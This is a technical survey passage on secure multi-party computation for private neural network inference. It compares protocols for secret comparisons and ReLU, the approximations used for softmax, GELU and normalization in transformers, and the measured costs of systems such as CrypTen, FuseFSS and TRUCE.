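Demmler and colleagues treat the two parties' keys in a garbled circuit as a third kind of sharing, alongside arithmetic and binary. With binary sharing, the parties can do all the cryptography in advance, but the evaluator of a garbled circuit has to decrypt every gate online.

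### Comparing block by block

Rathee and colleagues' 2020 protocol solves the same comparison with about a tenth of the traffic. It rests on a rule for numbers split into a high and a low part. The number x is smaller than y if its high part is smaller, or if the high parts are equal and its low part is smaller:

[x < y] = [x_high < y_high] ⊕ [x_high = y_high] · [x_low < y_low],

where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. XOR can replace "or" because the high part can't be both smaller and equal.

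The two ReLU examples from earlier show both cases. The parties write each number as two blocks of four bits.

| | 13, held as 35 and 234 | −3, held as 90 and 163 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison that gives the carry | 21 < 35 | 92 < 90 |
| Second party's blocks | 1 and 5 | 5 and 12 |
| First party's blocks | 2 and 3 | 5 and 10 |
| High block smaller | 1 | 0 |
| High blocks equal | 0 | 1 |
| Low block smaller | 0 | 0 |
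| Carry | 1 | 0 |

No party sees the zeros and ones in the lower half of the table. To compare the high blocks of 21 and 35, the second party draws two random bits, say 1 and 0, and prepares 16 messages, one for each possible value k of the first party's block. Message k contains the answers to "is 1 less than k?" and "is 1 equal to k?", XORed with the two random bits. The first party's block is 2, so it obtains message 2 by oblivious transfer. The true answers are 1 and 0, so message 2 contains 0 and 0. These two bits and the second party's random bits are XOR shares of the answers. The parties then use AND triples to apply the rule to neighbouring blocks, then to the merged results, and so on up a tree.

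Larger blocks mean fewer transfers, but each extra bit doubles the number of messages in a transfer. For 32-bit numbers, blocks of seven bits need the least traffic, 2,930 bits compared with 3,844 for blocks of four. By the same formula, a 64-bit ReLU takes 6,696 bits (837 bytes) and 8 rounds, including making all the random material without a dealer. The prefix tree, also without a dealer, needs about 8.5 kilobytes, nearly all of it for triples.

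Comparison is harder when the parties compute the linear layers modulo a number that is not a power of two, as many systems based on homomorphic encryption do. Modulo an odd n, a number counts as non-negative if it is below n/2, so its top bit no longer gives its sign. The parties have to determine whether the sum of the shares wrapped past n and whether the result is below n/2. A direct solution takes three comparisons. Rathee and colleagues use two comparisons in which one party's input is the same, and together these need about as much communication as one and a half separate comparisons. A 32-bit ReLU then takes 5,288 bits of communication, compared with 3,298 when the modulus is a power of two.

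Silent oblivious transfer, the newer kind with short seeds, has since cut the traffic much further. Cheetah, a two-party system, uses it to run the block comparison with about 11 bits of traffic per bit of input. Local computation then becomes the bottleneck. *SecONNds* reports that in tests with SqueezeNet, a small image network, comparisons accounted for 61 to 76 percent of the running time of three such systems but a small fraction of their traffic.

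*SecONNds* compares numbers one bit at a time instead of in blocks. At each bit position, the parties compute shares of "equal" without communicating, because equality is an XNOR, and shares of "smaller" with one AND. They then combine the positions one at a time, using one more AND for each. This takes less than 8 bits of communication per input bit. A batch of 8,192 comparisons of 32-bit numbers takes under 75 milliseconds of computation, compared with about 105 for Cheetah. If the triples have already been generated, *SecONNds* takes under 5 milliseconds.

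However, the number of rounds now grows with the number of bits, so finding the sign of one 64-bit number would take over a second between hospitals 20 milliseconds apart. The ripple-carry adder takes about as many rounds but uses one AND per bit position instead of two, so by that count it would need half the traffic.

### Reading only some of the bits

Maeng and Suh keep the binary adder but give it fewer bits. A 64-bit ring has room for long sums of products, but a layer's outputs are usually small numbers, so most of their high bits are copies of the sign bit.

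If each party keeps only the lowest k bits of its share, the shortened shares still add up to the secret modulo 2^k. The top bit of this k-bit sum equals the secret's sign as long as the secret lies between −2^(k−1) and 2^(k−1) − 1. For example, suppose k = 5 and the secret 13 has shares 35 and 234. The shortened shares are 3 and 10, which add up to 13, or 01101, so the sign bit is 0. If the secret −3 has shares 90 and 163, the shortened shares are 26 and 3, which add up to 29, or 11101, so the sign bit is 1.

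The method fails for numbers outside the range. The secret 20, held as shares 35 and 241, becomes 3 + 17 = 20, or 10100 in binary. The leading 1 makes it look negative, so the ReLU returns 0 instead of 20. The error sets the largest activations to zero without anyone noticing.

In the networks that Maeng and Suh tested, with 16 fractional bits, a k between 18 and 22 covered every value, so the parties dropped 66 to 72 percent of the bits without changing any result. With k = 22, the sign takes 56 ANDs instead of 181, and a ReLU takes 241 bits of communication per party instead of 491. Most of the remaining traffic comes from multiplying by the sign, which still needs the full 64 bits.

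The parties can also drop the lowest m bits of their shares, but this makes the comparison approximate. The shortened shares add up to either the secret divided by 2^m and rounded down, or one less than that. For a small positive secret, the sum can be −1, and the ReLU then wrongly returns 0. For example, take m = 2 and the secret 1, shared modulo 256. If the shares are 35 and 222, they become 8 and 55, which add up to 63, or −1 modulo 64, so the ReLU returns 0. If the shares are 33 and 224, they become 8 and 56, which add up to 64, or 0 modulo 64, so the ReLU correctly returns 1.

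Maeng and Suh equate this with pruning, a common technique that sets small activations to 0. But their proof allows a small activation to be either kept or set to 0, so the result is closer to random pruning. A positive secret x below 2^m becomes 0 with probability 1 − (x + 1)/2^m, which is one half for the secret 1 above. A very large negative number can also turn positive.

The experiments compared the HummingBird system with CrypTen on two servers with a 10-gigabit connection, using two sizes of ResNet on three datasets of small photographs.

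| Version | Bits used per ReLU | Average speedup | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only high bits dropped | 18 to 22 | 2.49× | none |
| High and low bits dropped | 8 on average | 4.93× | 0.3% |
| High and low bits dropped, network retrained | 6 on average | 5.34× | 1.2% |

A search program chose the bits for each group of layers. Using the same eight bits everywhere reduced accuracy by more than 8 percent. The weights were public in these tests, so ReLUs made up 93 percent of the original running time. With secret weights, the speedup would be smaller.

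Whether HummingBird avoids errors also depends on the data, because it picks k from the largest and smallest values that 1,024 validation images produce in each layer. A scan from a different machine could produce a larger value. A hospital can leave a margin with little extra work, since two more bits quadruple the range and add only six ANDs per ReLU.

### Comparing under a mask

Function secret sharing (FSS) needs a single online round for a comparison. The parties open the secret x under a random mask r, so that x̂ = x + r is public. Subtracting r from x̂ gives x back, and in binary subtraction the top bit of the result is

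sign of x = top bit of x̂ ⊕ top bit of r ⊕ [x̂_low < r_low],

where "low" means all bits below the top one. The last term is the borrow from the lower bits. The top bit of x̂ is public, and a dealer has handed out XOR shares of the top bit of r. Only the comparison remains, between a public number and a secret that the dealer knew in advance.

| | x = 13 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of x | 35 and 234 | 90 and 163 |
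| Mask r and its shares | 100 = 170 + 186 | 200 = 50 + 150 |
| Messages the parties exchange | 205 and 164 | 140 and 57 |
| Opened value x̂ | 113 | 197 |
| Top bit of x̂ | 0 | 1 |
| Top bit of r (secret) | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison of the low parts (secret) | 113 < 100: 0 | 69 < 72: 1 |
| Sign | 0 | 1 |

The dealer prepares the comparison by splitting a function into two keys. In the simplest version, each key is a table, written here as a row of bits. Suppose the public number z has three bits and the secret threshold is 6. The answers to "is z less than 6?" for z = 0 to 7 are 11111100. The dealer gives the first party a random row, 01101001, and the second party the XOR of the two rows, 10010101. If z is 5, the first party reads 0 and the second reads 1, which are XOR shares of the answer, 1. Neither party's row alone shows where the answers change.

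A table for 63-bit numbers would need 2^63 entries, so real keys compress it. Each key contains one random seed, plus a correction word for each bit position. Pentyala and colleagues describe the evaluation as a walk down a tree. At each bit of the public number, a party uses AES to expand its current seed into two new ones, keeps the one that matches the bit, and applies the correction word. While the number's bits agree with the threshold's, the two parties' seeds differ. The first bit where the number and the threshold disagree decides the comparison, and the correction word makes the parties' outputs XOR to 1 if the number is smaller and to 0 if it is larger. After that, both parties hold the same seed, so everything they add cancels.

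Each party sends 64 bits to compute a sign. In the protocol of Pentyala and colleagues, a whole ReLU takes 320 bits and three rounds, because converting the sign and multiplying by it are separate steps. The parties could merge these steps as in the earlier ReLU protocol. Since x̂ is already public, they would need to open only one more bit, for a total of 65 bits in two rounds. For the 200,704 ReLUs of the ResNet-18 layer, at 20 milliseconds per round and one gigabit per second, communication takes 0.12 seconds with separate steps and 0.05 with merged steps, compared with 0.28 for the prefix tree.

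### Wrap-around, masks and keys

The sum x + r often wraps around the ring. This does no harm to the sign, because the subtraction wraps back. It does matter for other thresholds. If r = 200 and the parties want to know whether x is less than 100 in the 8-bit ring, the numbers 0 to 99 become 200 to 255 and 0 to 43 under the mask, so one comparison is not enough. *FuseFSS* gives the rule

[x < β] = [x̂ < θ] ⊕ [x̂ < r] ⊕ w,

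where θ is r + β after wrapping, and w is 1 if that sum wrapped. For x = 13, the parties open 213. Here θ = 44 and w = 1, and 213 is below neither 44 nor 200, so the result is 1, as it should be.

Like the wrap count in rescaling, the bit w must stay secret-shared. The size of a key can also leak information about the mask, because a range of numbers splits into two pieces under some masks, as it did here, but not under others. *FuseFSS* pads every key to the same number of pieces so that a key's length does not depend on the mask.

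Each value needs its own mask, as in multiplication, because opening two values under the same mask would reveal their difference. Each key is made for one particular mask, so the parties also need a new key for every comparison.

A key has about one 128-bit word per input bit, so for every scan each party needs roughly a kilobyte to find the sign of a 64-bit number and 0.2 gigabytes for the ResNet-18 layer. Boyle and colleagues identify storing and sending these keys as the main bottleneck. They cut a general comparison key to between a quarter and a third of its previous size, and reduced the number of such keys in a ReLU from two to one. Each party must also run 63 AES steps in sequence for each comparison, though it can run the comparisons in a layer in parallel.

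A trusted dealer usually generates the comparison keys, but *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025) proposes protocols in which the computing parties generate the keys themselves. Short keys exist mainly for two parties. For larger groups with an honest majority, *DDH-based schemes for multi-party function secret sharing* (2026) reports keys up to ten times smaller than earlier ones and extends the technique to comparisons.

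### The answer is still a binary share

Nearly all of these methods leave the parties with XOR shares of one bit. In the block comparison, the sender's random bits are one share and the receiver's message is the other. In a garbled circuit, the lowest bits of the output keys are the shares. A masked FSS comparison gives XOR shares because the sign is an XOR of three terms. The parties then finish the ReLU as they do after a binary adder.

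Binary sharing also remains the natural form for combining comparison results. In the all-pairs argmax, for example, the parties AND many of these results, whichever method produced them. The main exception is the FSS gate for ReLU from Boyle and colleagues. Its keys encode the whole function, and the parties get arithmetic shares of the ReLU's output directly after one round.

### Which method to use

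The table compares the methods for one 64-bit ReLU. Traffic is the total for both parties. In every row except the last, the parties generate their random material themselves, using ordinary oblivious transfer extension.

| Method | Rounds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Binary adder, prefix tree | 9 online | 8.5 KB, of which 0.12 KB online |
| Same, on the lowest 22 bits | 8 online | 4.4 KB, of which 0.06 KB online |
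| Garbled circuit | 2 | 8.1 KB |
| Comparison by blocks | 8 | 0.84 KB |
| FSS | 3 online | 0.08 KB online, about 2 KB of keys from a dealer |

Garbled circuits are best when there are few comparisons but many of them would otherwise have to run one after another, as in a classifier's final argmax over nine diagnoses. By the gate counts above, a garbled circuit for the whole tournament needs less than 0.1 megabytes. At a delay of 20 milliseconds, it takes about 40 milliseconds, while the fastest argmax in the earlier comparison takes 200.

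For the ReLUs, comparing by blocks is the better choice for two hospitals with nobody to act as a dealer, since it takes the least total traffic. FSS is better if they trust a dealer and can receive and store the keys in advance. Boyle and colleagues recommend it when preprocessing traffic matters less than online traffic, or when network delay is the main problem.

Three or more hospitals that hold additive shares and want protection even if all but one collude usually use the binary adder, because garbled circuits and block comparisons in the forms above work between two parties, and FSS keys for larger groups are long. Dropping high bits helps the adder too, since the argument about shortened shares holds for any number of parties. It also reduces the traffic or key length of the two-party methods, which grows with the number of bits. An FSS key for the sign of a 22-bit value is about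 a third as long as one for a 64-bit value.

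## Softmax, GELU and normalization in transformers

Transformers, which also classify images, use curved functions for which the secret's sign is not enough.

The attention step turns each row of m scores into weights that add up to 1, using softmax:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₘ)).

Between two linear layers, most transformers apply GELU, a smoothed ReLU:

GELU(x) = (x/2) · (1 + erf(x/√2)),

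where erf, the Gaussian error function, rises from −1 to 1. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from each token's list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, which takes an inverse square root. Neither sharing computes exponentials, reciprocals or roots directly, so the parties have to build them from simpler steps.

*MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT-Base took 59 seconds to process a 512-token text with CrypTen, compared with less than one second without MPC. Communication took 46.4 seconds, including 34.1 for softmax, 9.6 for GELU and 2.5 for the matrix products. Softmax's share grows with the length of the text because every token has a score for every other token. Based on the model's dimensions, going from 128 to 512 tokens increases the number of exponentials from 2.4 million to 37.7 million, while the number of GELUs grows only from 4.7 million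 to 18.9 million.

### Exponentials and reciprocals from products

CrypTen stays with arithmetic shares and approximates the exponential by

e^x ≈ (1 + x/2^n)^(2^n).

The parties approximate e^x by dividing x by 2^n, adding 1 and squaring the result n times. With n = 8 and x = −1, they get 0.3672 instead of 0.3679. The relative error is about x²/2^(n+1), so it reaches 3 percent at x = −4. A larger n reduces this error but amplifies rounding error, since the squarings multiply a relative error in the base by 2^n. With 16 fractional bits and n = 8, a rounding error of 2^−16 in the base changes the result by 0.4 percent.

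For the reciprocal of x, Knott and colleagues use Newton's iteration, which improves a guess y by

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ(2 − x·yₙ).

The iteration converges because each step squares the error 1 − x·yₙ, since 1 − x·yₙ₊₁ = (1 − x·yₙ)². An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. An error larger than 1 in magnitude grows instead, so the starting value must lie between 0 and 2/x. CrypTen starts from y₀ = 3e^(0.5−x) + 0.003.

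Each iteration takes two sequential multiplications, each followed by a rescaling. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) reports 28 rounds for a reciprocal in CrypTen, which is consistent with eight squarings for the starting value and ten iterations. Those 28 products need 28 rescalings, and dividing by 2^8 at the start adds another. With two parties, each sends 384 bytes per reciprocal, six times as much as for a ReLU, and can rescale locally. With three parties, CrypTen also needs a round for every rescaling, so a reciprocal takes 57 rounds, or 1.1 seconds if each round between hospitals takes 20 milliseconds.

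The inverse square root can be computed with a similar iteration, yₙ₊₁ = yₙ(3 − x·yₙ²)/2. Kei and Chow compute a starting value in eight communication rounds, then run five iterations of two rounds each. Layer normalization needs only one inverse square root per token, and its mean and variance require only sums and products.

### Bad starting values and overflow

The table follows CrypTen's reciprocal for two inputs.

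| Iteration | Guess for 1/4 | Error 1 − xy | Guess for 1/1,000 | Error 1 − xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0936 | 0.626 | 0.003 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.1521 | 0.391 | −0.003 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.2117 | 0.153 | −0.015 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.2441 | 0.023 | −0.255 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.2499 | 0.0006 | −65.5 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 0.2500 | 0.0000003 | −4.3 million | 4.3 billion |

For x = 1,000, the starting value exceeds 2/x, and the sixth iteration needs a product of −4.3 billion. With 16 fractional bits, the 64-bit ring can hold magnitudes only up to about 2.1 billion before rescaling, so the product wraps around and the parties continue with a wrong value. This happens for every input above about 667. In softmax, the sum in the denominator can be as large as the number of tokens, so a text of 1,024 tokens with nearly equal scores would trigger it. For inputs close to 0, the iterations converge too slowly. For x = 0.0001,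 ten iterations reach only 40 percent of the true value.

The remedy is to scale the input into a safe range with 1/x = a · 1/(ax), where a is a public constant. *SecFormer* (2024), a system for private transformers, uses this to bring the denominator of its softmax substitute into the range from 0.001 to 2.99. The owner has to choose the constant in advance, based on typical data.

The exponential also overflows for inputs above about 21.5. At e^20, if two parties rescale by local shifts, the chance of a gross failure is already about 11 percent per rescaling. Most systems therefore first subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. All the exponents are then 0 or negative, and the sum of the exponentials lies between 1 and m.

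Very negative inputs also cause errors. At x = −600, the base 1 + x/256 is about −1.34, and squaring it eight times gives a value above 10^32. *SecMoE* (2026) describes how BumbleBee, a two-party system, returns 0 for inputs below −13. BumbleBee uses 18 fractional bits, and e^(−13) is smaller than the smallest step they can represent.

Subtracting the maximum requires comparisons, so even this route needs binary shares. For 128 scores, Kei and Chow count 116 rounds per softmax in CrypTen. The exponential and reciprocal take 36 of them, and finding the maximum takes most of the rest.

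CrypTen approximates GELU using the first terms of a power series for erf. Knott and colleagues say this series converges poorly above 1. With the default setting, their formula gives about 104 at x = 3, where erf is almost exactly 1. They attribute the larger numerical errors of their vision transformer to this series.

### Comparisons choose the polynomial

GELU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large ones. The parties can therefore use comparisons to find out which region the input is in, and evaluate a low-degree polynomial on arithmetic shares. A simple version with three pieces is

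- 0 if x < −2,
- x²/4 + x/2 if −2 ≤ x < 2,
- x if x ≥ 2.

The three-piece approximation is never more than about 0.1 away from GELU. Each piece has the form (ax + b)x, so the parties only have to choose a and b without learning which piece applies. They compute shares of two bits, p = [x ≥ −2] and q = [x ≥ 2], and convert them to arithmetic shares. Each party can then compute its shares of a = (p − q)/4 and b = (p + q)/2 from its own shares of p and q.

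| x | p | q | a | b | Result | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.3125 | 1.400 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.996 |

For x = 1.5 in the ring modulo 256 with two fractional bits, the encoded a is p − q and the encoded b is 2(p + q). If the parties hold shares 90 and 167 of p = 1 and shares 31 and 225 of q = 0, their shares of a are 59 and 198, which add up to 1 modulo 256. Their shares of b are 242 and 16, which add up to 2. These sums encode the correct values, a = 1/4 and b = 1/2.

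With the prefix tree and 64-bit shares, the parties find both signs in the same seven rounds, convert the bits in one more, and multiply twice. The three-piece function therefore takes 982 bits per party and 10 rounds, compared with 491 bits and 9 rounds for a ReLU, which has two pieces.

Real systems use better polynomials. *EncFormer* (2026) uses the piecewise approximation of GELU from BOLT, an earlier two-party system, with breakpoints at −2.7 and 2.7. Between the breakpoints, BOLT approximates GELU(x) − x/2, which has the same value at x and −x, so one degree-four polynomial in |x| covers both sides. *SecMoE* uses six pieces of degree two or less.

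Kei and Chow use a different symmetry. The difference between GELU and ReLU is also the same for x and −x, and it vanishes for large inputs. They approximate it between −4 and 4 by a sum of eight sines. The parties can compute a sine in one round. They open x + r, reduced to one period, and use

sin(x) = sin(x + r)·cos(r) − cos(x + r)·sin(r)

with prepared shares of sin(r) and cos(r). At x = 1 the eight terms add up to −0.157, so the result is 0.843 instead of 0.841. The largest error is 0.0046, about half of BOLT's 0.0094, and the protocol takes 19 rounds instead of 20.

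Parties can also combine the two kinds of sharing to compute exponentials of negative numbers. *CryptoGen* (2026), a system for private text generation, writes e^x as 2^(−z) · e^p, where z is a whole number and p lies between −0.693 and 0. For x = −3, z is 4 and p is −0.227. A short polynomial gives e^p = 0.797 on arithmetic shares, and dividing by 2^4 gives 0.0498, which is e^(−3). Since z is secret, the parties divide by using its shared bits to select right shifts, by 1 place if the lowest bit is set, by 2 if the next bit is set, and so on.

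### One comparison key and one lookup key

Designers usually write a separate protocol for each of these functions, with its own comparisons and wrap corrections. *FuseFSS* replaces them with a compiler, a program that turns a description of the function into a protocol for two servers. The description lists the intervals, a polynomial for each, and any extra bits the function needs. The servers open the masked input x̂ = x + r, as in any comparison with function secret sharing (FSS), and evaluate at most two kinds of key on it.

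1. A packed comparison returns binary shares of all the bits the function needs, such as the sign or the carry for an exact rescaling.
2. An interval lookup returns arithmetic shares of the coefficients for the interval that contains x.

The servers then evaluate the polynomial with multiplication triples. They already have shares of x because x = x̂ − r, where x̂ is public and r is secret-shared.

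The three-piece function above needs only the lookup. With the mask r = 100 in the toy ring, the dealer moves every boundary by 100 and puts this table into the keys:

| Opened x̂ | Input x | Encoded a | Encoded b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 91 | below −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 92 to 99 | −2 to just below 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 to 107 | 0 to just below 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 108 to 227 | 2 and above | 0 | 4 |
| 228 to 255 | below −2 | 0 | 0 |

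The input 1.5 is encoded as 6 and opens as 106 after masking, and the servers get shares of 1 and 2. Each server's key alone hides the table's boundaries and coefficients. The region below −2 appears twice because the mask shifted it across the end of the ring.

With 64-bit shares, this takes 3 rounds and 320 bits per server, compared with 10 rounds and 982 bits for the binary adder, but the dealer must deliver a key for every input. *FuseFSS* hides the mask by padding the keys, which raises the time for one batch of GELUs from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds. Even so, its activation functions run 1.6 to 2.5 times faster than in Sigma, a 2024 system for two servers, and its keys are about a fifth to a sixth of the size. Both systems use the same approximations, so the gains do not come from lower precision there. In 13 tests with BERT and GPT models, accuracy ranged from 0.25 percentage points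 below ordinary floating-point inference to 0.59 above it.

The compiler in *FuseFSS* handles only functions of a single number, but a softmax also needs the maximum of a whole row. For BERT-Base, *FuseFSS* cuts the time for the exponentials and reciprocals from 223 to 49 milliseconds, but the time for the maximum only from 93 to 77, so the maximum then takes almost half of the softmax time.

### Softmax without a maximum

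Kei and Chow avoid the maximum by computing the softmax gradually. The softmax of s · x is the same for every position when s = 0, and it is the wanted result when s = 1. The parties start with y = 1/m everywhere and move from one end to the other in t small steps:

y ← y + (1/t) · (x − ⟨x, y⟩) · y,

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products xⱼyⱼ. For the scores 1 and 0, two steps take the first weight from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.742. The exact value is 0.731.

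This works only if the largest and smallest scores differ by at most t, so the parties first clip the scores to the range from −4 to 12 and use 16 steps. The whole softmax takes 41 rounds for any number of tokens. At a delay of 20 milliseconds, that is 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for CrypTen's 116 rounds.

Clipping can change the result considerably. Scores of 20 and 12 should give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, but clipping the 20 to 12 makes the weights equal. Kei and Chow argue that a word usually relates closely to only a few others, so most scores are small. They report accuracy comparable to that of the unprotected model on three language tasks, and they kept that conclusion when they corrected their evaluation figures in December 2025. A hospital whose model produces larger scores would need a wider clipping range and more steps.

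Greater accuracy also takes more time in systems that protect against malicious parties. *SecDVA* (2026), a framework for assessing the value of training data, reports a mean softmax error of 0.0001 for inputs between −10 and 10, compared with 0.0051 for SHARK. It sends 1.95 times as much data as SHARK and takes 1.66 times as long, but it takes 19 percent as long as a version of SHARK rebuilt for higher precision.

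### Changing the model instead

The model owner can also replace the curved functions with ones that suit the protocol and retrain the model. Li, Shao and colleagues replace GELU with a polynomial that other researchers had designed to imitate ReLU:

0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5.

This takes one squaring and no comparison. It is a poor approximation, since it gives 0.5 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = −4, where GELU is practically 0. For softmax they use

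(xᵢ + c)² / ((x₁ + c)² + … + (xₘ + c)²)

with a constant c. This needs no exponential or maximum, though it still needs a reciprocal. A milder option, which Mohassel and Zhang proposed in 2017, puts ReLU(x) in place of (x + c)².

The altered model starts from the original model's weights and learns by knowledge distillation to match the original's internal values in every layer and its final outputs. The table shows results for BERT-Base on IMDb, a set of film reviews, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

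| Version of BERT-Base | IMDb accuracy | Speedup | GLUE average | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original functions | 94.1 | 1× | 82.8 | 1× |
| Quadratic GELU, ReLU softmax | 94.0 | 2.6× | 81.1 | 1.9× |
| Quadratic GELU, quadratic softmax | 93.9 | 5.3× | 80.3 | 2.2× |
| Same, retrained without distillation | 87.3 | 5.3× | 60.9 | 2.2× |

Inference speeds up more on the film reviews because they are four times as long. Distillation is essential here, but Li, Shao and colleagues found that 2 to 5 percent of the training examples were enough on the four tasks they checked.

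Some individual GLUE tasks had larger losses than the average. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 57.8 to 52.6, and the score for rating how similar two sentences are fell from 89.1 to 80.3. Kei and Chow say this approach loses more than 5 percent, which fits these two tasks but not the average. They also object that the extra training is not always possible. A hospital that trained its own classifier can usually do this training, but one that licensed a finished model may not have suitable data.

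Among later systems, *SecFormer* keeps the quadratic softmax but computes GELU precisely, and still needs retraining. PUMA, a three-party system, approximates both functions closely enough to avoid retraining, according to *Comet* (2025). *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026), which privately chooses the language model to answer a query, replaces GELU with ReLU and also uses ReLU in the softmax. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes ReLU as too inaccurate a substitute for GELU. However, the two functions differ by at most 0.17, and the quadratic is much less accurate, so accuracy depends mainly on whether the owner retrains the model.

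Other designs change or remove the attention step. MPCViT uses a form of attention without softmax, and Knott and colleagues suggest image models without any attention. These approaches only work with models built for them, so a hospital could not use them for an existing GPT-style model.

*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with a state-space model, which reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary, so its computation grows linearly with the text's length. The two-party system uses homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and arithmetic shares for the remaining exponentials, activations and normalizations, which it evaluates with comparisons, polynomials and Newton steps. After retraining with these approximations, the model stays close to its unprotected accuracy on long documents. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 77 minutes on one GPU.

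## Measured cost of whole models

Published times for one private run of a neural network range from under 10 milliseconds to several hours. Network size explains part of that range, and test conditions explain much of the rest.

1. Were the weights secret? With public weights, the linear layers need no messages. Such a figure does not apply to hospitals that want to hide their classifiers from each other.
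2. Does the figure include preprocessing? Online times leave out the triples or the dealer's keys, which can be more than ten times as large as the messages the parties exchange.
3. Which network connected the parties? Some tests run both parties on one machine, where rounds take almost no time.

Published results are hard to compare because the systems' assumptions and measurements vary so much. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) checked all 1,891 pairs of 62 systems on eight points, including what stays secret, which parties may be corrupt, which costs count and how fast the network is. Only one pair passed every check, because one group had rebuilt the other's system for a comparison. Even those two groups disagree about whether the user's preprocessing belongs in the total time.

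Of the 62 systems, 49 hide both the input and the weights, so most private transformer designs address the hospitals' problem. Forty-two of the 62 report end-to-end measurements, 11 report only the online phase, and the other nine report something narrower.

### Public and secret weights

Some of the fastest results still assume public weights. Pentyala and colleagues won their track of the iDASH 2026 privacy and security competition with one such program. The organizers ran it on two workstations with H100 GPUs, connected at more than 1 gigabit per second. In batches of 64, it made 10,000 predictions in 91.5 seconds, an average of 9.2 milliseconds each. But the protocol needs 37 rounds, so two hospitals 20 milliseconds apart would wait at least 0.74 seconds for a single prediction.

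In tests by Pentyala and colleagues, the dealer took 78 seconds to preprocess a batch of 512 predictions, or 152 milliseconds each. This is about 15 times the online time, which excludes preprocessing. Each server needs more than 10 megabytes of keys per prediction but sends only 0.5 megabytes online.

They also counted the traffic for a version of the same model in which the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret. The last two columns of the table split their totals between comparisons and linear layers. When only the drug is secret, all the traffic comes from comparisons, at 40 bytes each with function secret sharing (FSS) and about a kilobyte each with a binary adder. Multiplying these figures by the number of comparisons in the fully secret version gives its comparison traffic, and the rest of each total is assigned to the linear layers.

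| Secret inputs | Comparison method | Comparisons | Rounds | Traffic per server | Comparisons' part | Linear layers' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, protein, weights | Binary adder | 435,000 | 1,727 | 481 MB | 455 MB | 26 MB |
| Drug, protein, weights | FSS | 435,000 | 90 | 41.5 MB | 17.4 MB | 24 MB |
| Drug only | Binary adder | 12,624 | 1,549 | 13.2 MB | 13.2 MB | 0 |
| Drug only | FSS | 12,624 | 37 | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB | 0 |

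The two remainders nearly agree because both versions compute the linear layers in the same way. With a binary adder, the linear layers account for about 5 percent of the traffic. With FSS, they account for 58 percent because the comparisons use much less traffic. Hiding the weights therefore adds proportionally more to a system with fast comparisons than to one with slow comparisons.

Keeping only the drug secret, instead of all inputs, reduces the traffic 82-fold with FSS. Part of the reduction comes from making the weights public. The protein is public too, so the servers can process it without MPC, which removes 97 percent of the comparisons.

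### CrypTen in 2021

CrypTen, which later systems use as a baseline, keeps both the weights and the data secret. Knott and colleagues reported that two parties could classify a photograph in 2.49 seconds with ResNet-18 and in 8.47 seconds with ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. A trusted third party supplied the triples.

The parties ran as separate processes on one machine, each with its own P100 GPU. The link between the GPUs carried 600 gigabytes per second, compared with 25 for a fast data-centre link between two machines and 0.125 for a gigabit line. On a gigabit line, two hospitals 20 milliseconds apart would need roughly 6 seconds for communication alone to run ResNet-18. The network has 2.3 million ReLUs, and its max pooling takes another 1.6 million comparisons. With the prefix-tree ReLU described earlier, these require 0.24 gigabytes of communication per party and, with the linear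 layers, about 207 rounds.

The speech recogniser ran 300 to 1,000 times slower than in ordinary PyTorch, with ReLU conversions causing most of the overhead. On CPUs, the parties spent most of their time computing. GPUs made the private version 10 to 100 times faster, after which communication became the bottleneck. With eight parties on GPUs, communication took 63 percent of the time, even though all eight ran on one machine.

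### A trusted third party, an enclave and MPC

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares MPC with two simpler ways of testing a secret model on secret data. It aims to let model owners take part in public rankings without seeing the test questions, which might otherwise end up in their training data. A hospital that tests its classifier on another hospital's scans has the same problem.

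In the simplest arrangement, both owners send everything to a trusted third party. An alternative is an enclave, a protected environment on a computer that even its operator can't read. The enclave tests used an H100 GPU in its confidential mode. The MPC tests ran Sigma, the two-server FSS system, with secret weights on two machines, each with an H100, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The language models processed samples of 100 tokens.

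| Model | Test examples | Third party | Enclave | MPC | MPC / third party | MPC traffic per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 598 | 0.32 GB |
| BERT-base | 1,821 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.32 s | 965 | 0.79 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 5,010 | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 1,461 | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B | 5,153 | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 s | 232 | 38.6 GB |

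The enclave took 1 percent longer than the third party for Llama2-7B and 18 percent longer for BERT-base. MPC took hundreds of times longer. At these speeds, the whole Llama2-7B test would take 4.6 minutes with a third party and 17.6 hours with MPC. MPC would also send about 199,000 gigabytes, which would take 18 days over a gigabit line.

The ratios are a poor guide to the cost of MPC. Llama2-7B and Airavata are almost the same size and took almost the same time under MPC. Their ratios differ by a factor of six because the unprotected Llama2-7B ran six times slower than the unprotected Airavata.

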